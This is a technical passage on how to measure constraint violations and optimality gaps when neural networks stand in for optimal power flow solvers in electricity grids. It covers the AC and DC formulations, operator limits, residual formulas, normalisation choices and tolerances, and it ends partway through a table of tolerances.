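# Measuring constraint violation and optimality gap when neural networks replace optimisation solvers in power systems

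## Know what a learned power-flow solver has to get right

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand on an electricity grid while respecting the grid's physics and equipment limits. Grid operators and electricity markets solve versions of it around the clock, using optimisation programs that can be slow on large grids. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the answer instead. Such a learned solver, which many papers call a "proxy" or "surrogate", predicts a dispatch (a set of generator outputs) from the demand, often orders of magnitude faster than a conventional program.

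An ordinary neural network does not guarantee that the dispatch it predicts will satisfy the constraints, so an evaluation has to measure both constraint violation and optimality gap. Constraint violation is how far the prediction violates each physical law or limit, and the optimality gap is how far its cost is from that of a proper solution. Both depend on the exact form of the optimisation problem.

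### The full problem, AC-OPF

A grid model is a set of buses joined by lines. A bus is a node, typically in a substation, where generators, loads (customers' demand) and lines connect. Because the grid runs on alternating current, the voltage at each bus has a magnitude $V$ and a phase angle $\theta$, which describes the timing of its wave relative to the waves at other buses. Power also has two components, active and reactive. Active power, measured in megawatts, does the work that customers pay for. Reactive power, measured in megavars, flows back and forth between sources and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. It delivers no net energy, but voltages depend heavily on it. Engineers usually divide voltage magnitudes and power by fixed base values and write the results in per unit (p.u.). With a base of 100 MVA, 0.5 p.u. of active power is 50 MW.

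AC-OPF is the full nonlinear form of the problem. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, a benchmark of thirteen learned and hybrid methods, write its objective as a sum of quadratic cost curves, one per generator:

$$\min_{P_g,\,Q_g,\,V,\,\theta}\ \sum_{i}C_i(P_{g,i}),\qquad C_i(p)=\alpha_i+\beta_i\,p+\gamma_i\,p^2$$

Here $P_{g,i}$ is the active output of generator $i$, $Q_{g,i}$ is its reactive output and $C_i$ is its cost curve. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is a fixed cost, $\beta_i$ is a price per unit of output, and $\gamma_i$ makes each additional megawatt cost more than the last. The sum doesn't include reactive power or voltage, so a prediction can get both badly wrong without changing the cost, as long as the active outputs stay the same.

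Two equations must hold at every bus $i$, one for each kind of power:

$$P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}=V_i\sum_{j}V_j\left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right)$$

$$Q_{g,i}-Q_{d,i}=V_i\sum_{j}V_j\left(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}-B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

The left side is generation at the bus minus demand there, $P_{d,i}$ or $Q_{d,i}$. The right side is the power the grid carries away from the bus. The sum runs over all buses $j$, including $i$ itself, and $\theta_{ij}$ means $\theta_i-\theta_j$. $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are the conductance and susceptance entries of the grid's admittance matrix, which describes how readily current passes between two buses. Both entries are zero for two different buses with no line between them.

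The rest of the problem consists of limits:

$$P_{g,i}^{\min}\le P_{g,i}\le P_{g,i}^{\max},\qquad Q_{g,i}^{\min}\le Q_{g,i}\le Q_{g,i}^{\max},\qquad V_i^{\min}\le V_i\le V_i^{\max}$$

$$-\theta_{ij}^{\Delta}\le\theta_i-\theta_j\le\theta_{ij}^{\Delta},\qquad (P_{ij}^f)^2+(Q_{ij}^f)^2\le (S_{ij}^{\max})^2$$

The first row keeps each generator within its active and reactive capability and each bus within its voltage band. In the second row, $\theta_{ij}^{\Delta}$ is the largest angle difference allowed across the line from $i$ to $j$, $P_{ij}^f$ and $Q_{ij}^f$ are the active and reactive power flowing on that line, and $S_{ij}^{\max}$ is the line's rating in apparent power, which combines active and reactive power. The voltages at the two ends of a line determine its flows. A final condition, $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$, fixes the angle at a reference bus, because only differences between angles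 have physical meaning.

Even a small grid has many of these conditions. The 118-bus test case in the benchmark has 54 generators and 186 lines, so a single prediction has to satisfy 236 balance equations and, counting both ends of every line, roughly 1,200 inequalities at once. The products of voltages and the sines and cosines also make the problem non-convex, so a solver can return a solution that is cheaper than those near it but not the cheapest overall.

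### The linear approximation, DC-OPF

Much of the literature works with a simpler problem. DC-OPF (the name is misleading, as the grid it describes still runs on alternating current) fixes every voltage magnitude at 1.0 p.u., neglects the resistance of the lines and assumes small angle differences, so that $\sin\theta_{ij}\approx\theta_{ij}$. Put $V_i=V_j=1$ and $G_{ij}=0$ into the active balance equation and what remains is

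$$P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}=\sum_{j}B_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j),\qquad -P_{ij}^{\max}\le B_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j)\le P_{ij}^{\max}$$

The second expression replaces the apparent-power limit with a limit $P_{ij}^{\max}$ on active flow. The reactive equation drops out, along with every constraint on reactive output and voltage.

This distortion grows with the loading. Take a line with $B_{ij}=10$ p.u. and no resistance, with both ends at 1.0 p.u. At an angle difference of 0.05 radians, the linear formula gives 50 MW on a 100 MVA base, and the sine formula gives 49.98 MW. At 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, the linear formula gives 500 MW, but the true flow is 479 MW. The linear model also omits losses. Each line's flow appears with opposite signs in the balance equations at its two ends, so the flows cancel when the equations are summed over all buses. Total generation then equals total demand exactly,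 which never happens on a real grid.

A learned solver with no violations on DC-OPF may therefore still propose a dispatch that puts voltages out of range. The linear problem still matters in practice, though. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), who compiled the *PGLearn* collection of more than ten million solved OPF cases, point out that the simplified formulations are closer than AC-OPF to what electricity markets solve every day.

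### Why operators solve it again and again

*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes how independent system operators, which run the grid and the wholesale market in much of the United States, re-run their economic dispatch every five minutes. The grid hardly changes between runs; mostly the demand and the output of wind and solar plants do. Operators also study uncertainty by solving for a large number of possible demands at once, which makes the computing time of a conventional solver a real obstacle. Having so many near-identical problems, each with a known solution, makes for an attractive training set.

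In the simplest design, the neural network takes the active and reactive demand at every bus and predicts the whole solution: generator outputs, voltage magnitudes and angles. Its prediction may violate any of the constraints, including the balance equations. In the basic AC method from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, the neural network predicts only the voltage magnitudes at generator buses and the active output of every generator except one, the slack generator. A power flow calculation then finds the remaining values by solving the balance equations, without optimising anything. If it converges, the balance equations hold, but the prediction error appears elsewhere, for example as a slack generator above its maximum output or an overloaded line. In DC-OPF, the slack output is simply total demand minus the output of the other generators.

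Researchers train these neural networks in several ways. The oldest is to copy: solve many cases with a conventional program and minimise the distance between its solutions $y$ and the predictions $\hat y$. A second approach adds penalties for violations to that distance. In Van Hentenryck's notation the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\|y-\hat y\|+\lambda\,|h(\hat y)|+\nu\,\max(0,-g(\hat y))$$

where $h=0$ stands for the equations, $g\ge 0$ for the limits, and the weights $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are either constants or numbers that grow during training for as long as violations persist. A third approach needs no solved cases and minimises the generation cost plus penalties for violations. The balance between those two terms is delicate, because with too small a penalty the cheapest thing to learn is a dispatch that leaves some demand unserved. There are mixtures too. Some add the mathematical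 conditions for optimality to the penalties, some use reinforcement learning with a reward built from cost and violations, and others correct the prediction afterwards.

Penalties help, sometimes a lot, but according to Van Hentenryck, a neural network trained with them still almost always violates constraints on cases it has not seen. Suppose the cheapest generator should run at its maximum of 100 MW, as cheap generators often should. A predictor whose errors scatter evenly around the right answer will put it above 100 MW half the time, however small the errors are. A final layer that restricts each output to its permitted range fixes this for a single generator, but it does not enforce line-flow limits or power balance, because those depend on many outputs at once.

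### How a conventional solver stops

The reference solver, which supplies the solutions for comparison, works differently. For AC-OPF it is often Ipopt, an open-source optimiser. It starts from a guess and improves it step by step, each time computing residuals, the amounts by which the current point fails the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum. The point must satisfy the equations and the limits. The slope of the cost must also balance a weighted sum of the slopes of the constraints. The weights, called multipliers, measure how much the optimal cost would change if each constraint shifted slightly. The multiplier of a limit may not be negative, and it must be zero unless the solution sits at that limit. The solver returns its point once all residuals fall below a set tolerance, and reports failure if it cannot get them there.

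A neural network produces no such report. It performs a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions and always returns an answer, even when no dispatch can meet the demand. Klamkin and colleagues therefore class learned solvers as heuristics and say that conventional solvers offer stronger guarantees.

The usual datasets hide this difference. Liu and colleagues attempted 50,000 load patterns for each test grid and kept only those for which the solver converged to a feasible solution. PGLearn moves the cases without a solution to a separate file, outside the training and test sets. Both choices are reasonable because a prediction can't be compared with a reference solution that doesn't exist. But a good score on such a test set doesn't show how a learned solver behaves when the right response is to raise an alarm.

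### What a violation does to a grid

On a real grid, supply and demand balance at every instant, whatever the schedule. If a dispatch falls 50 MW short of demand and losses, the missing energy first comes from the generators' rotating mass, so they slow down and the frequency drops. Automatic controls then raise the output of other units, which need spare capacity to respond. For continental Europe, the European Union's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation defines the standard frequency range as 50 millihertz either side of the nominal 50 Hz. It allows a steady deviation of at most 200 millihertz and gives operators 15 minutes to restore the frequency. The first tier of reserve must be fully active within 30 seconds. Whether a given shortfall matters depends on how much of that reserve is left and on what else goes wrong in the meantime.

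A mismatch at a single bus is a bigger problem when the neural network also predicts voltages and angles, because the predicted voltages then do not describe a state the grid could be in. The line flows computed from them are not real flows, so finding them all within the line ratings does not show that the grid's actual flows would be.

Violating a generator's limits also causes power shortfalls and voltage problems. A unit scheduled for 110 MW that can produce only 100 MW leaves a 10 MW shortfall. A unit at the end of its reactive range can no longer hold the voltage at its bus, so the voltage drifts.

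An overloaded line heats up. The conductor expands and sags, and if the overload lasts, the line suffers damage or protective equipment trips it, which pushes its flow onto its neighbours. Time is what counts, and the more current a line carries, the less time it takes to do damage, as PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states, teaches its operators. PJM accordingly gives a line several ratings where AC-OPF has one. A line can run at its normal rating indefinitely. Above that come the emergency ratings, and above those the load-dump rating, at which a line should survive for at least 15 minutes without tripping. The manual that PJM (2026) issues for transmission operations sets these deadlines for exceedances in real time, the line ratings being those for the default case with a single emergency rating:

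| Limit exceeded | Time to correct | May dispatchers cut off customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal line rating | 15 minutes | No |
| Emergency line rating | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Load-dump line rating | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Normal voltage, high or low | 15 minutes | No |
| Emergency low voltage | 5 minutes | If voltages are decaying |
| Load-dump low voltage | Immediately | If analysis shows a risk of collapse |

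The steps between ratings can be narrow. If the owner of an important line calculates the same value for its short-term emergency and load-dump ratings, PJM requires the owner to submit an emergency rating at least 3% lower, so that dispatchers get some warning. On such a line, a 3% overload can be enough to cut the time for correcting it from 15 minutes to 5. PJM's ratings also vary with air temperature and between day and night, so a learned solver trained with one fixed $S_{ij}^{\max}$ may have learned a limit that does not apply today. In the US dispatch models that Van Hentenryck describes, line limits are soft, meaning the optimiser may exceed them at a steep penalty price, so even a reference solution can contain an overload.

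High voltage endangers equipment, while low voltage threatens the whole system because it can keep falling until it collapses. PJM's baseline band for most of its grid is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., with an emergency limit at 0.92 and a load-dump limit at 0.90. On its 500 kV lines, however, the normal band is 1.00 to 1.10, so a predicted voltage of 0.99 p.u. is a violation there but acceptable on most of the grid. European limits also vary. The EU guideline allows 0.90 to 1.05 p.u. (a ceiling of 420 kV) on the 400 kV grid of continental Europe, but lets Spain go up to 1.0875 (435 kV). For connections between 110 and 300 kV, the normal ceiling is 1.118 p.u. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016) requires large customers' installations at those voltages to be able to stay connected between 1.118 and 1.15 p.u., but only for a time that each operator sets at 20 to 60 minutes.

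Equipment that disconnects can make the voltage worse for the equipment still connected. On 28 April 2025, generators in south-western Spain tripped one after another on overvoltage, and each trip removed plant that had been absorbing reactive power. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, only 24 seconds passed between the first large trip and the loss of every AC line to France and Morocco. The blackout, which did not involve a learned solver, affected all of continental Spain and Portugal.

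The limit on angle differences is the least intuitive of the set. A wide angle between two buses indicates heavy loading and a grid closer to losing synchronism. It can also keep a tripped line out of service, because a relay blocks reconnection if the angle across the open gap is too large. PJM keeps a margin of ten degrees below the relay's setting at 500 kV buses.

PJM's operators keep every line within its normal rating, and they also choose a dispatch that would keep the remaining lines within their emergency ratings after the sudden loss of any single element. The AC-OPF problem as written above does not include this second requirement. European operators follow a similar rule and must repeat the analysis at least every 15 minutes. Security-constrained OPF adds a set of constraints for each possible failure. Most learned solvers target OPF without these constraints, so zero violation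 means only that the dispatch is acceptable while every element stays in service.

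## Compute equality and inequality violations and normalise them

When a learned solver uses a calculation to complete its neural network's prediction, the result always satisfies the constraints that the calculation enforces, even if the network is inaccurate. The quantities that the network predicts determine where the errors appear instead.

### Where the prediction errors end up

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained two designs on the same four grids, which range from 57 to 793 buses. In the setpoint design, which they call the power neural network, the neural network predicts the generators' active outputs and voltage magnitudes, and a power flow calculation finds the rest, as in the basic AC method in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues.

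The slack generator absorbs the errors in active power. If the neural network sets each of the 53 non-slack generators on the 118-bus grid 1 MW too low, the slack generator has to produce about 53 MW more than it should, apart from a small change in losses. If the 1 MW errors have random signs, its error is typically nearer 7 MW, the square root of 53. Errors in the voltage settings mostly affect the reactive outputs, and both kinds of error shift the voltages at load buses and the flows on lines. On the 300-bus test set, the basic version of the setpoint design broke no active-power limits, but its worst reactive violation was 0.40 p.u. (40 megavars) and its worst line overload was 1.20 p.u.

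In the voltage design, the neural network predicts the voltage at every bus, as a pair of numbers that fixes both magnitude and angle. Multiplying these voltages by the admittance matrix gives the currents, and voltages and currents together give the power $\hat P_i$ that the grid carries away from each bus. (A hat marks a value that the neural network predicts or that follows from its prediction.) Generation then comes from the balance equation:

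$$\hat P_{g,i}=\hat P_i+P_{d,i}$$

At a bus with a generator, balance holds by construction, so an error appears as generator output outside its limits. At a bus without one, the formula should give zero generation. If customers there demand 80 MW and the predicted voltages bring in only 75 MW, the formula gives 5 MW of generation, which is the mismatch. On the 300-bus test set, the basic voltage design had a worst line overload of only 0.13 p.u., but one generator's output was 3.80 p.u. (380 MW) outside its active-power limits.

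Giraud and colleagues consider generator violations less serious than line flow and voltage violations, because an operator can clamp a generator's setpoint to its limit but has no direct control over line flows and most voltages. However, clamping moves the error into the power balance. If the predicted voltages imply 120 MW from a unit with a maximum of 100 MW, clamping it to 100 MW leaves that bus 20 MW short.

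The voltage design is also very sensitive to small errors on some lines, so a small average voltage error does not guarantee a small mismatch. The current on a line is roughly the voltage difference between its ends multiplied by its susceptance, which is very large for a line with very low impedance. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 p.u. Its susceptance is $1/0.0002=5{,}000$ p.u., so an error of 0.01 p.u. in the voltage difference becomes a current error of $5{,}000\times0.01=50$ p.u. At nominal voltage that is 5,000 MVA, more than the entire 4,242 MW load of the 118-bus grid. On a line with a susceptance of 10 p.u., the same error produces only 10 MVA. An error in magnitude mainly distorts reactive flow, while an error of 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) in the angle difference distorts active flow by about as much. If the voltages at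 both ends are off by the same amount, the errors cancel and the flow is still correct.

Either design still leaves some choice about which constraint the error appears in. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) compare their neural solver with an earlier one, HH-MPNN. HH-MPNN predicts reactive outputs through a final layer that keeps them within their limits, so its reactive-limit violation is exactly zero. GENCO calculates reactive output at generator buses from the balance equation, so the reactive mismatch at those buses is exactly zero. On the 118-bus grid, the mean reactive mismatch is 0.199 megavars for HH-MPNN and 0.005 for GENCO, but GENCO exceeds reactive limits by 0.002 megavars on average. Which solver looks better therefore depends on whether limit violations or mismatches are compared.

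The contrast is much greater on large grids. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five neural solvers on four public grids of 2,312 to 5,658 buses and on a model of the Korean grid. Three of the solvers complete their predictions by solving the power flow equations, and they satisfy the balance equations at 99.9% of buses or more, counting residuals up to 0.01 as zero. But one of these three, DC3, keeps only 53% of generators within their reactive power limits on the largest grid. The other two solvers predict generator outputs, voltages and angles together. They keep almost every generator within its limits, but satisfy the active power balance at only 6% to 52% of buses.

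### A residual for each constraint

A complete score needs a formula for every family of constraints. For the balance equations, it is the left side minus the right side:

$$r_i^P=\hat P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}-\hat V_i\sum_j\hat V_j\left(G_{ij}\cos\hat\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\hat\theta_{ij}\right)$$

$$r_i^Q=\hat Q_{g,i}-Q_{d,i}-\hat V_i\sum_j\hat V_j\left(G_{ij}\sin\hat\theta_{ij}-B_{ij}\cos\hat\theta_{ij}\right)$$

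A negative residual means the bus is short of power, and a positive one means it has a surplus. The equality violation is the absolute value of the residual. Puech and colleagues also combine the active and reactive residuals into one number per bus, $\sqrt{(r_i^P)^2+(r_i^Q)^2}$, so a bus with mismatches of 3 MW and 4 megavars has a combined mismatch of 5 MVA.

One formula covers every quantity $x$ with a lower and an upper limit, which means active output, reactive output and voltage magnitude:

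$$v(\hat x)=\max(0,\ \hat x-x^{\max})+\max(0,\ x^{\min}-\hat x)$$

At most one of the two terms can be positive. The remaining limits apply to lines:

$$v_{ij}^{\theta}=\max\left(0,\ |\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j|-\theta_{ij}^{\Delta}\right),\qquad v_{ij}^{S}=\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{(\hat P_{ij}^f)^2+(\hat Q_{ij}^f)^2}-S_{ij}^{\max}\right)$$

The flow limit needs checking at both ends of each line, because losses and the line's capacitance make the two flows differ. DC-OPF has fewer constraints to check. The balance residual becomes $\hat P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}-\sum_jB_{ij}(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)$, the line violation is $\max(0,\ |B_{ij}(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)|-P_{ij}^{\max})$, and the generators' active-power limits are unchanged.

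The evaluator has to compare each difference with zero before adding the results. Spare capacity on one line does not relieve an overload on another, but if the evaluator sums the raw differences first, a line 20 MVA under its rating cancels out a line 20 MVA over its rating, and the total does not show the overload.

Papers also differ on whether to square the flow and its limit before subtracting. The AC-OPF flow limit is written in squared form, and some evaluations compute the violation directly from it. Suppose a line rated at 2 p.u. carries 2.2 p.u. and a line rated at 0.5 p.u. carries 0.7 p.u. Both exceed their limits by 0.2 p.u., or 20 MVA on a 100 MVA base. In squared form the violations are $4.84-4=0.84$ and $0.49-0.25=0.24$. The larger line's violation is then 3.5 times the smaller line's, although its overload is only 10% of its rating and the smaller line's is 40%.

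An evaluator can leave out a family of constraints if the architecture makes them impossible to violate. Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) openly do this in *LUMINA*, a benchmark of eight neural architectures. They rescale every prediction to lie within the generator and voltage limits, and report only the balance and line-flow residuals.

### Scaling by the constraint's own limit or range

Raw violations are hard to compare. An excess of 0.02 p.u. hardly matters on a generator, where it is 2 MW, but it is a fifth of the permitted voltage range of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. Evaluators therefore divide each violation by a scale, and the choice of scale can change a result by a factor of a hundred.

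The simplest way to normalise a violation is to divide it by the limit. A line rated at 200 MVA that carries 210 MVA is 5% over, which an operator can compare directly with the line's emergency ratings. This works less well for generator outputs and voltages. Many generators have a minimum output of zero, so a predicted output of −1 MW can't be expressed as a percentage of the limit. Voltage violations look deceptively small as percentages, because 1.07 p.u. is only 1.9% above a limit of 1.05 p.u.

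Puech and colleagues accept that dividing each violation by its own limit before averaging would be more informative. They instead divide the mean violation by the mean limit, because very small limits make the average of individual ratios sensitive to outliers and the results they compare with lack the necessary detail. The two measures can differ widely. If two lines rated at 1,000 MVA and 10 MVA are each overloaded by 5 MVA, their overloads are 0.5% and 50% of their ratings, which average about 25%. The mean violation divided by the mean limit is $5/505$, or about 1%. On the 118-bus grid, the ratio of means is 0.0018% for GENCO and 0.0556% for HH-MPNN. GENCO therefore has the smaller total overload, but a small line could still be at 150% of its rating with either model.

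Owerko, Gama and Ribeiro (2022), in *Unsupervised Optimal Power Flow Using Graph Neural Networks*, divide by the width of the permitted range:

$$\frac{v(\hat x)}{x^{\max}-x^{\min}}$$

Dividing by the width of the allowed range suits voltages well. A 5% violation is 0.005 p.u. at a bus with a range of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., and 0.001 p.u. at a bus with a range of 0.99 to 1.01 p.u. Owerko and colleagues consider deviations of this size insignificant if they are brief or intermittent. On the 118-bus grid, however, their worst voltage violation was 25.28% of the range. With a range of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., that would mean a voltage of about 1.075 or 0.925 p.u., and the lower figure is barely above PJM's emergency limit of 0.92 p.u.

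Dividing a generator's violation by its operating range can mislead. A schedule of 1,010 MW is a 10% violation for a nuclear unit that must run between 900 and 1,000 MW but a 1% violation for a gas plant that can run between 0 and 1,000 MW, although the grid is short of 10 MW in both cases. The division is undefined when the two limits are equal, as they are for a synchronous condenser, which supplies only reactive power and so has a minimum and maximum active output of zero. In that case, Owerko and colleagues divide by the average range of all constraints of the same type, which gives a finite number but no longer relates the violation to the machine's own range.

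Neither scale works for the balance equations, because they have no upper or lower limit. Their violations can instead be divided by the demand at the bus, which works well where the load is sizeable but is impossible where there is no demand. The 793-bus grid of Giraud and colleagues has 503 loads, so at least 290 of its buses have no demand.

### Scaling by the size of the whole problem

To avoid dividing by zero, other papers use one scale for the whole grid. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, work with linear problems such as DC-OPF. If $Ay=b$ stands for the equations and $Dy\le d$ for the limits, their two measures are

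$$\frac{\|A\hat y-b\|_2}{1+\|b\|_2},\qquad\frac{\|\max(D\hat y-d,\ 0)\|_2}{1+\|d\|_2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Conventional optimisation solvers use ratios of this kind to decide when to stop. In the balance equations, the right-hand side $b$ is the demand, so the first measure compares the mismatches with the demand vector. The 1 in the denominator keeps the ratio finite when the right-hand side is zero.

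The 1 in the denominator also makes the result depend on the units. A mismatch of 0.5 p.u. in a problem with a single load of 1 p.u. gives $0.5/(1+1)=25\%$. In megawatts, the same mismatch gives $50/(1+100)=49.5\%$. The difference shrinks on a large grid because the demand norm is much bigger than 1 in either unit.

The measure for limits has a worse problem, because its denominator includes limits that never bind. Suppose a grid has 100 lines, each rated at 1 p.u., and one of them is 0.5 p.u. over. The norm of the ratings is 10, and the violation is $0.5/11=4.5\%$. If one of the other lines is given a nominal rating of 99 p.u., which is effectively no limit, the norm rises to 99.5 and the violation for the same overload falls to 0.5%. Owerko and colleagues point out that the standard 118-bus case does have line limits so high that they would never bind.

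Results on different grids are therefore hard to compare. In the DC-OPF experiments of Constante Flores and colleagues, DC3 has a mean inequality violation of 0.999 on the 118-bus grid and 0.210 on the 200-bus grid. The first value is alarming because the excesses taken together are about as large as the whole vector of limits. But the two denominators contain different limits, so the difference in values does not mean that the 200-bus dispatches are five times safer.

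Puech and colleagues divide the balance residuals by the mean absolute injection, which is the average amount of power a bus feeds into the grid or draws from it. If the injections kept their signs, they would add up to little more than the losses, and the denominator would be close to zero. For OPF, GENCO's largest active mismatch by this measure is 0.176%, on a 2,000-bus grid. The mean mismatch there is 0.0587 MW per bus, which implies a mean absolute injection of about 33 MW. This scale is easy to interpret and needs no special treatment for buses without load.

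The weakness of this ratio is that both its parts are averages. When GENCO solves the power flow problem on the 118-bus grid with every line in service, its mean residual is 0.28% of the mean apparent power at a bus. That is negligible if the error is spread evenly, but the figure would be the same if 117 buses had no mismatch and one had a mismatch of 33% of the mean apparent power, since $0.28\%\times118\approx33\%$. Residuals larger than this do occur. Puech and colleagues report that the largest residuals of every neural solver they tested often exceed several times the mean apparent power.

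To get a score they can compare across grids of different sizes, Jin and colleagues take the norm of the balance residuals and the norm of the line-flow violations for each test case. They average each norm over the test cases, add the two averages, and divide by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of buses. If every bus has a mismatch of size $r$, the norm is $\sqrt{Nr^2}=r\sqrt N$, so dividing by $\sqrt N$ gives back $r$. For balance residuals, the result is a root-mean-square mismatch per bus. It is still in the units of the residuals, so it does not show whether a mismatch is large for the bus concerned. The line violations are also divided by $\sqrt N$, although a grid generally has more lines than buses.

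This score would stay level from one grid to the next if grid size alone made the raw norm grow, but it rises for a transformer that Jin and colleagues trained to copy solved cases. The score is about 0.06 on 30 buses, 0.17 on 57, 0.69 on 118 and 15.4 on 500, and then hardly changes at 15.6 on 2,000. Taken at face value, the residuals per bus grow far faster than the grid up to 500 buses. However, the paper also reports a "total violation norm" of 15.387 for a model trained from scratch on the 500-bus grid. If that is the same quantity before division by $\sqrt{500}$, the normalised score would be 0.69, no worse than on 118 buses. Applying or omitting the division changes the 500-bus score by a factor of 22, so a published score of this kind should come with its formula.

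### One mismatch on several scales

The same violation can look very different on different scales. Suppose a grid has 100 buses with a load of 1 p.u. each, and the prediction satisfies every balance equation except one, where the bus is 0.5 p.u. (50 MW) short. The mismatch is 50% of that bus's load but $0.5/100=0.5\%$ of total load. The norm of the demand vector is $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the right-hand-side measure gives $0.5/(1+10)=4.5\%$. Dividing the norm of the residuals by $\sqrt{100}$ gives 0.05 p.u.

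The table adds three variations. In one, all 100 buses are short by 0.005 p.u. In another, one bus is 0.5 p.u. short and a different bus has 0.5 p.u. too much. The last column puts the original mismatch in a grid of 10,000 such buses.

| Measure | One bus short by 0.5 | All buses short by 0.005 | One short, one over by 0.5 | One of 10,000 buses short by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mismatch as a share of the bus's load | 50% | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
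| Mean absolute mismatch as a share of mean load | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Net mismatch as a share of total load | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.005% |
| Norm of residuals divided by one plus norm of demand | 4.5% | 0.45% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Norm of residuals divided by $\sqrt N$ | 0.05 p.u. | 0.005 p.u. | 0.071 p.u. | 0.005 p.u. |

The first two columns describe very different predictions. In one, every bus is short by half a megawatt, which reserves would easily cover. In the other, one bus receives half the power its customers need, which means that the predicted voltages around it are wrong. The mean and the net total are the same for both predictions, but the two norms differ between them by a factor of ten because squaring gives extra weight to large residuals.

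That advantage disappears in the last column, where dividing by $\sqrt N$ gives 0.005 p.u. for one bad bus among 10,000, the same score as the grid where all 100 buses are slightly short. The right-hand-side measure also falls, from 4.5% to 0.5%, although the faulty bus is unchanged. Only the largest mismatch relative to the bus's own load stays the same. An evaluation that uses a grid-wide scale should therefore also report the largest single mismatch, in megawatts if the bus has no load.

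### How errors at different buses cancel

The zero in the third column of the table comes from adding residuals with their signs. This net total is useful because it measures how far total generation misses demand plus losses, which is the amount reserves have to make up, but it doesn't show where the mismatches are. The 50 MW surplus at one bus has to flow to the bus that is short, and this unpredicted flow may overload the lines along the way.

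The voltage design itself causes some of this cancellation. If the prediction puts the flow on a line 10 MW too high, the line takes 10 MW too much from the bus at one end and delivers 10 MW too much at the other, apart from losses. When neither bus has a generator, the two mismatches are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the system total, whatever their size. The error of 50 p.u. on a line with very low impedance would barely change that total.

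Giraud and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the load that their neural networks serve in two ways. The system-wide score lets positive and negative mismatches offset each other. The per-bus score takes the absolute mismatch at each bus first. These are the results for the basic voltage design:

| Grid | Active load, system-wide | Active load, per bus | Reactive load, system-wide | Reactive load, per bus |
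|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| 118 buses | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| 300 buses | 99.1% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| 793 buses | 99.2% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 81.7% |

Following earlier work, Giraud and colleagues accept a system-wide imbalance of up to 1%. On the 793-bus grid, the neural network meets this threshold for active power, scoring 99.2% system-wide but 89.5% per bus. At the grid's nominal load of 13,218 MW, a 0.8% imbalance is 106 MW. If every load were off by 10.5%, the individual mismatches would add up to 1,388 MW, and more than nine-tenths of that would cancel out in the system total.

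The neural network's per-bus active shortfall more than doubles between the 300-bus and 793-bus grids, from 4.6% to 10.5%, although its system totals are about as good on both. The choice of score also affects comparisons between training methods. Giraud and colleagues trained a second version of each neural network with a penalty meant to lower its worst-case violations. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty lowers the voltage design's system-wide score for active load from 99.2% to 98.7%. The per-bus score falls from 89.5% to 84.9% for active load, and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive load.

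## Set tolerances and combine violations into reported figures

Testing a learned solver on 1,000 cases of the 118-bus grid produces more than 1.4 million values to check. An evaluator has to set a tolerance below which a violation counts as zero, then combine the rest into a few figures. Either choice can change whether the same predictions look safe or useless.

### How small a violation counts as zero

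Numerical methods rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so a feasibility check needs a tolerance, a size below which it treats a violation as zero. Conventional solvers use very small tolerances. In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) ran Ipopt with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ on constraint violations. On a 100 MVA base, $10^{-8}$ p.u. of power is one watt.

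A neural network is unlikely to meet that tolerance. Most neural networks compute in single precision, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ apart, so rounding alone can shift an output of 1 p.u. by more than $10^{-8}$. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) instead uses $10^{-4}$ p.u. (10 kW), which it notes is 100 times the default absolute tolerance of optimisation solvers.

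Kemabonta and colleagues also applied looser thresholds when they scored predictions. They tested GridSFM, a Microsoft model pretrained on dozens of grids, on synthetic grids of Texas and South Carolina. They counted a line as overloaded above 100.1% of its rating, and a generator as outside its limits when it violated them by more than 0.1 MW or 0.1 megavar. The threshold for voltages was $10^{-4}$ p.u. They reported the size of the mismatch at a bus without applying a threshold.

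Giraud and colleagues accept a far looser tolerance, a system-wide imbalance of 1%. In megawatts, this tolerance grows with the grid's load, from 12.5 MW on their 57-bus grid to 132 MW on the 793-bus grid and 238 MW on the 300-bus grid, which has the highest load of the four.

| Check | Tolerance | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ipopt's constraints, as set by Kemabonta and colleagues | $10^{-8}$ p.u. | 1 W |
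| Power balance, Chen and colleagues | $10^{-4}$ p.u. | 10 kW |
| Generator output, Kemabonta and colleagues | 0.1 MW | 100 kW |
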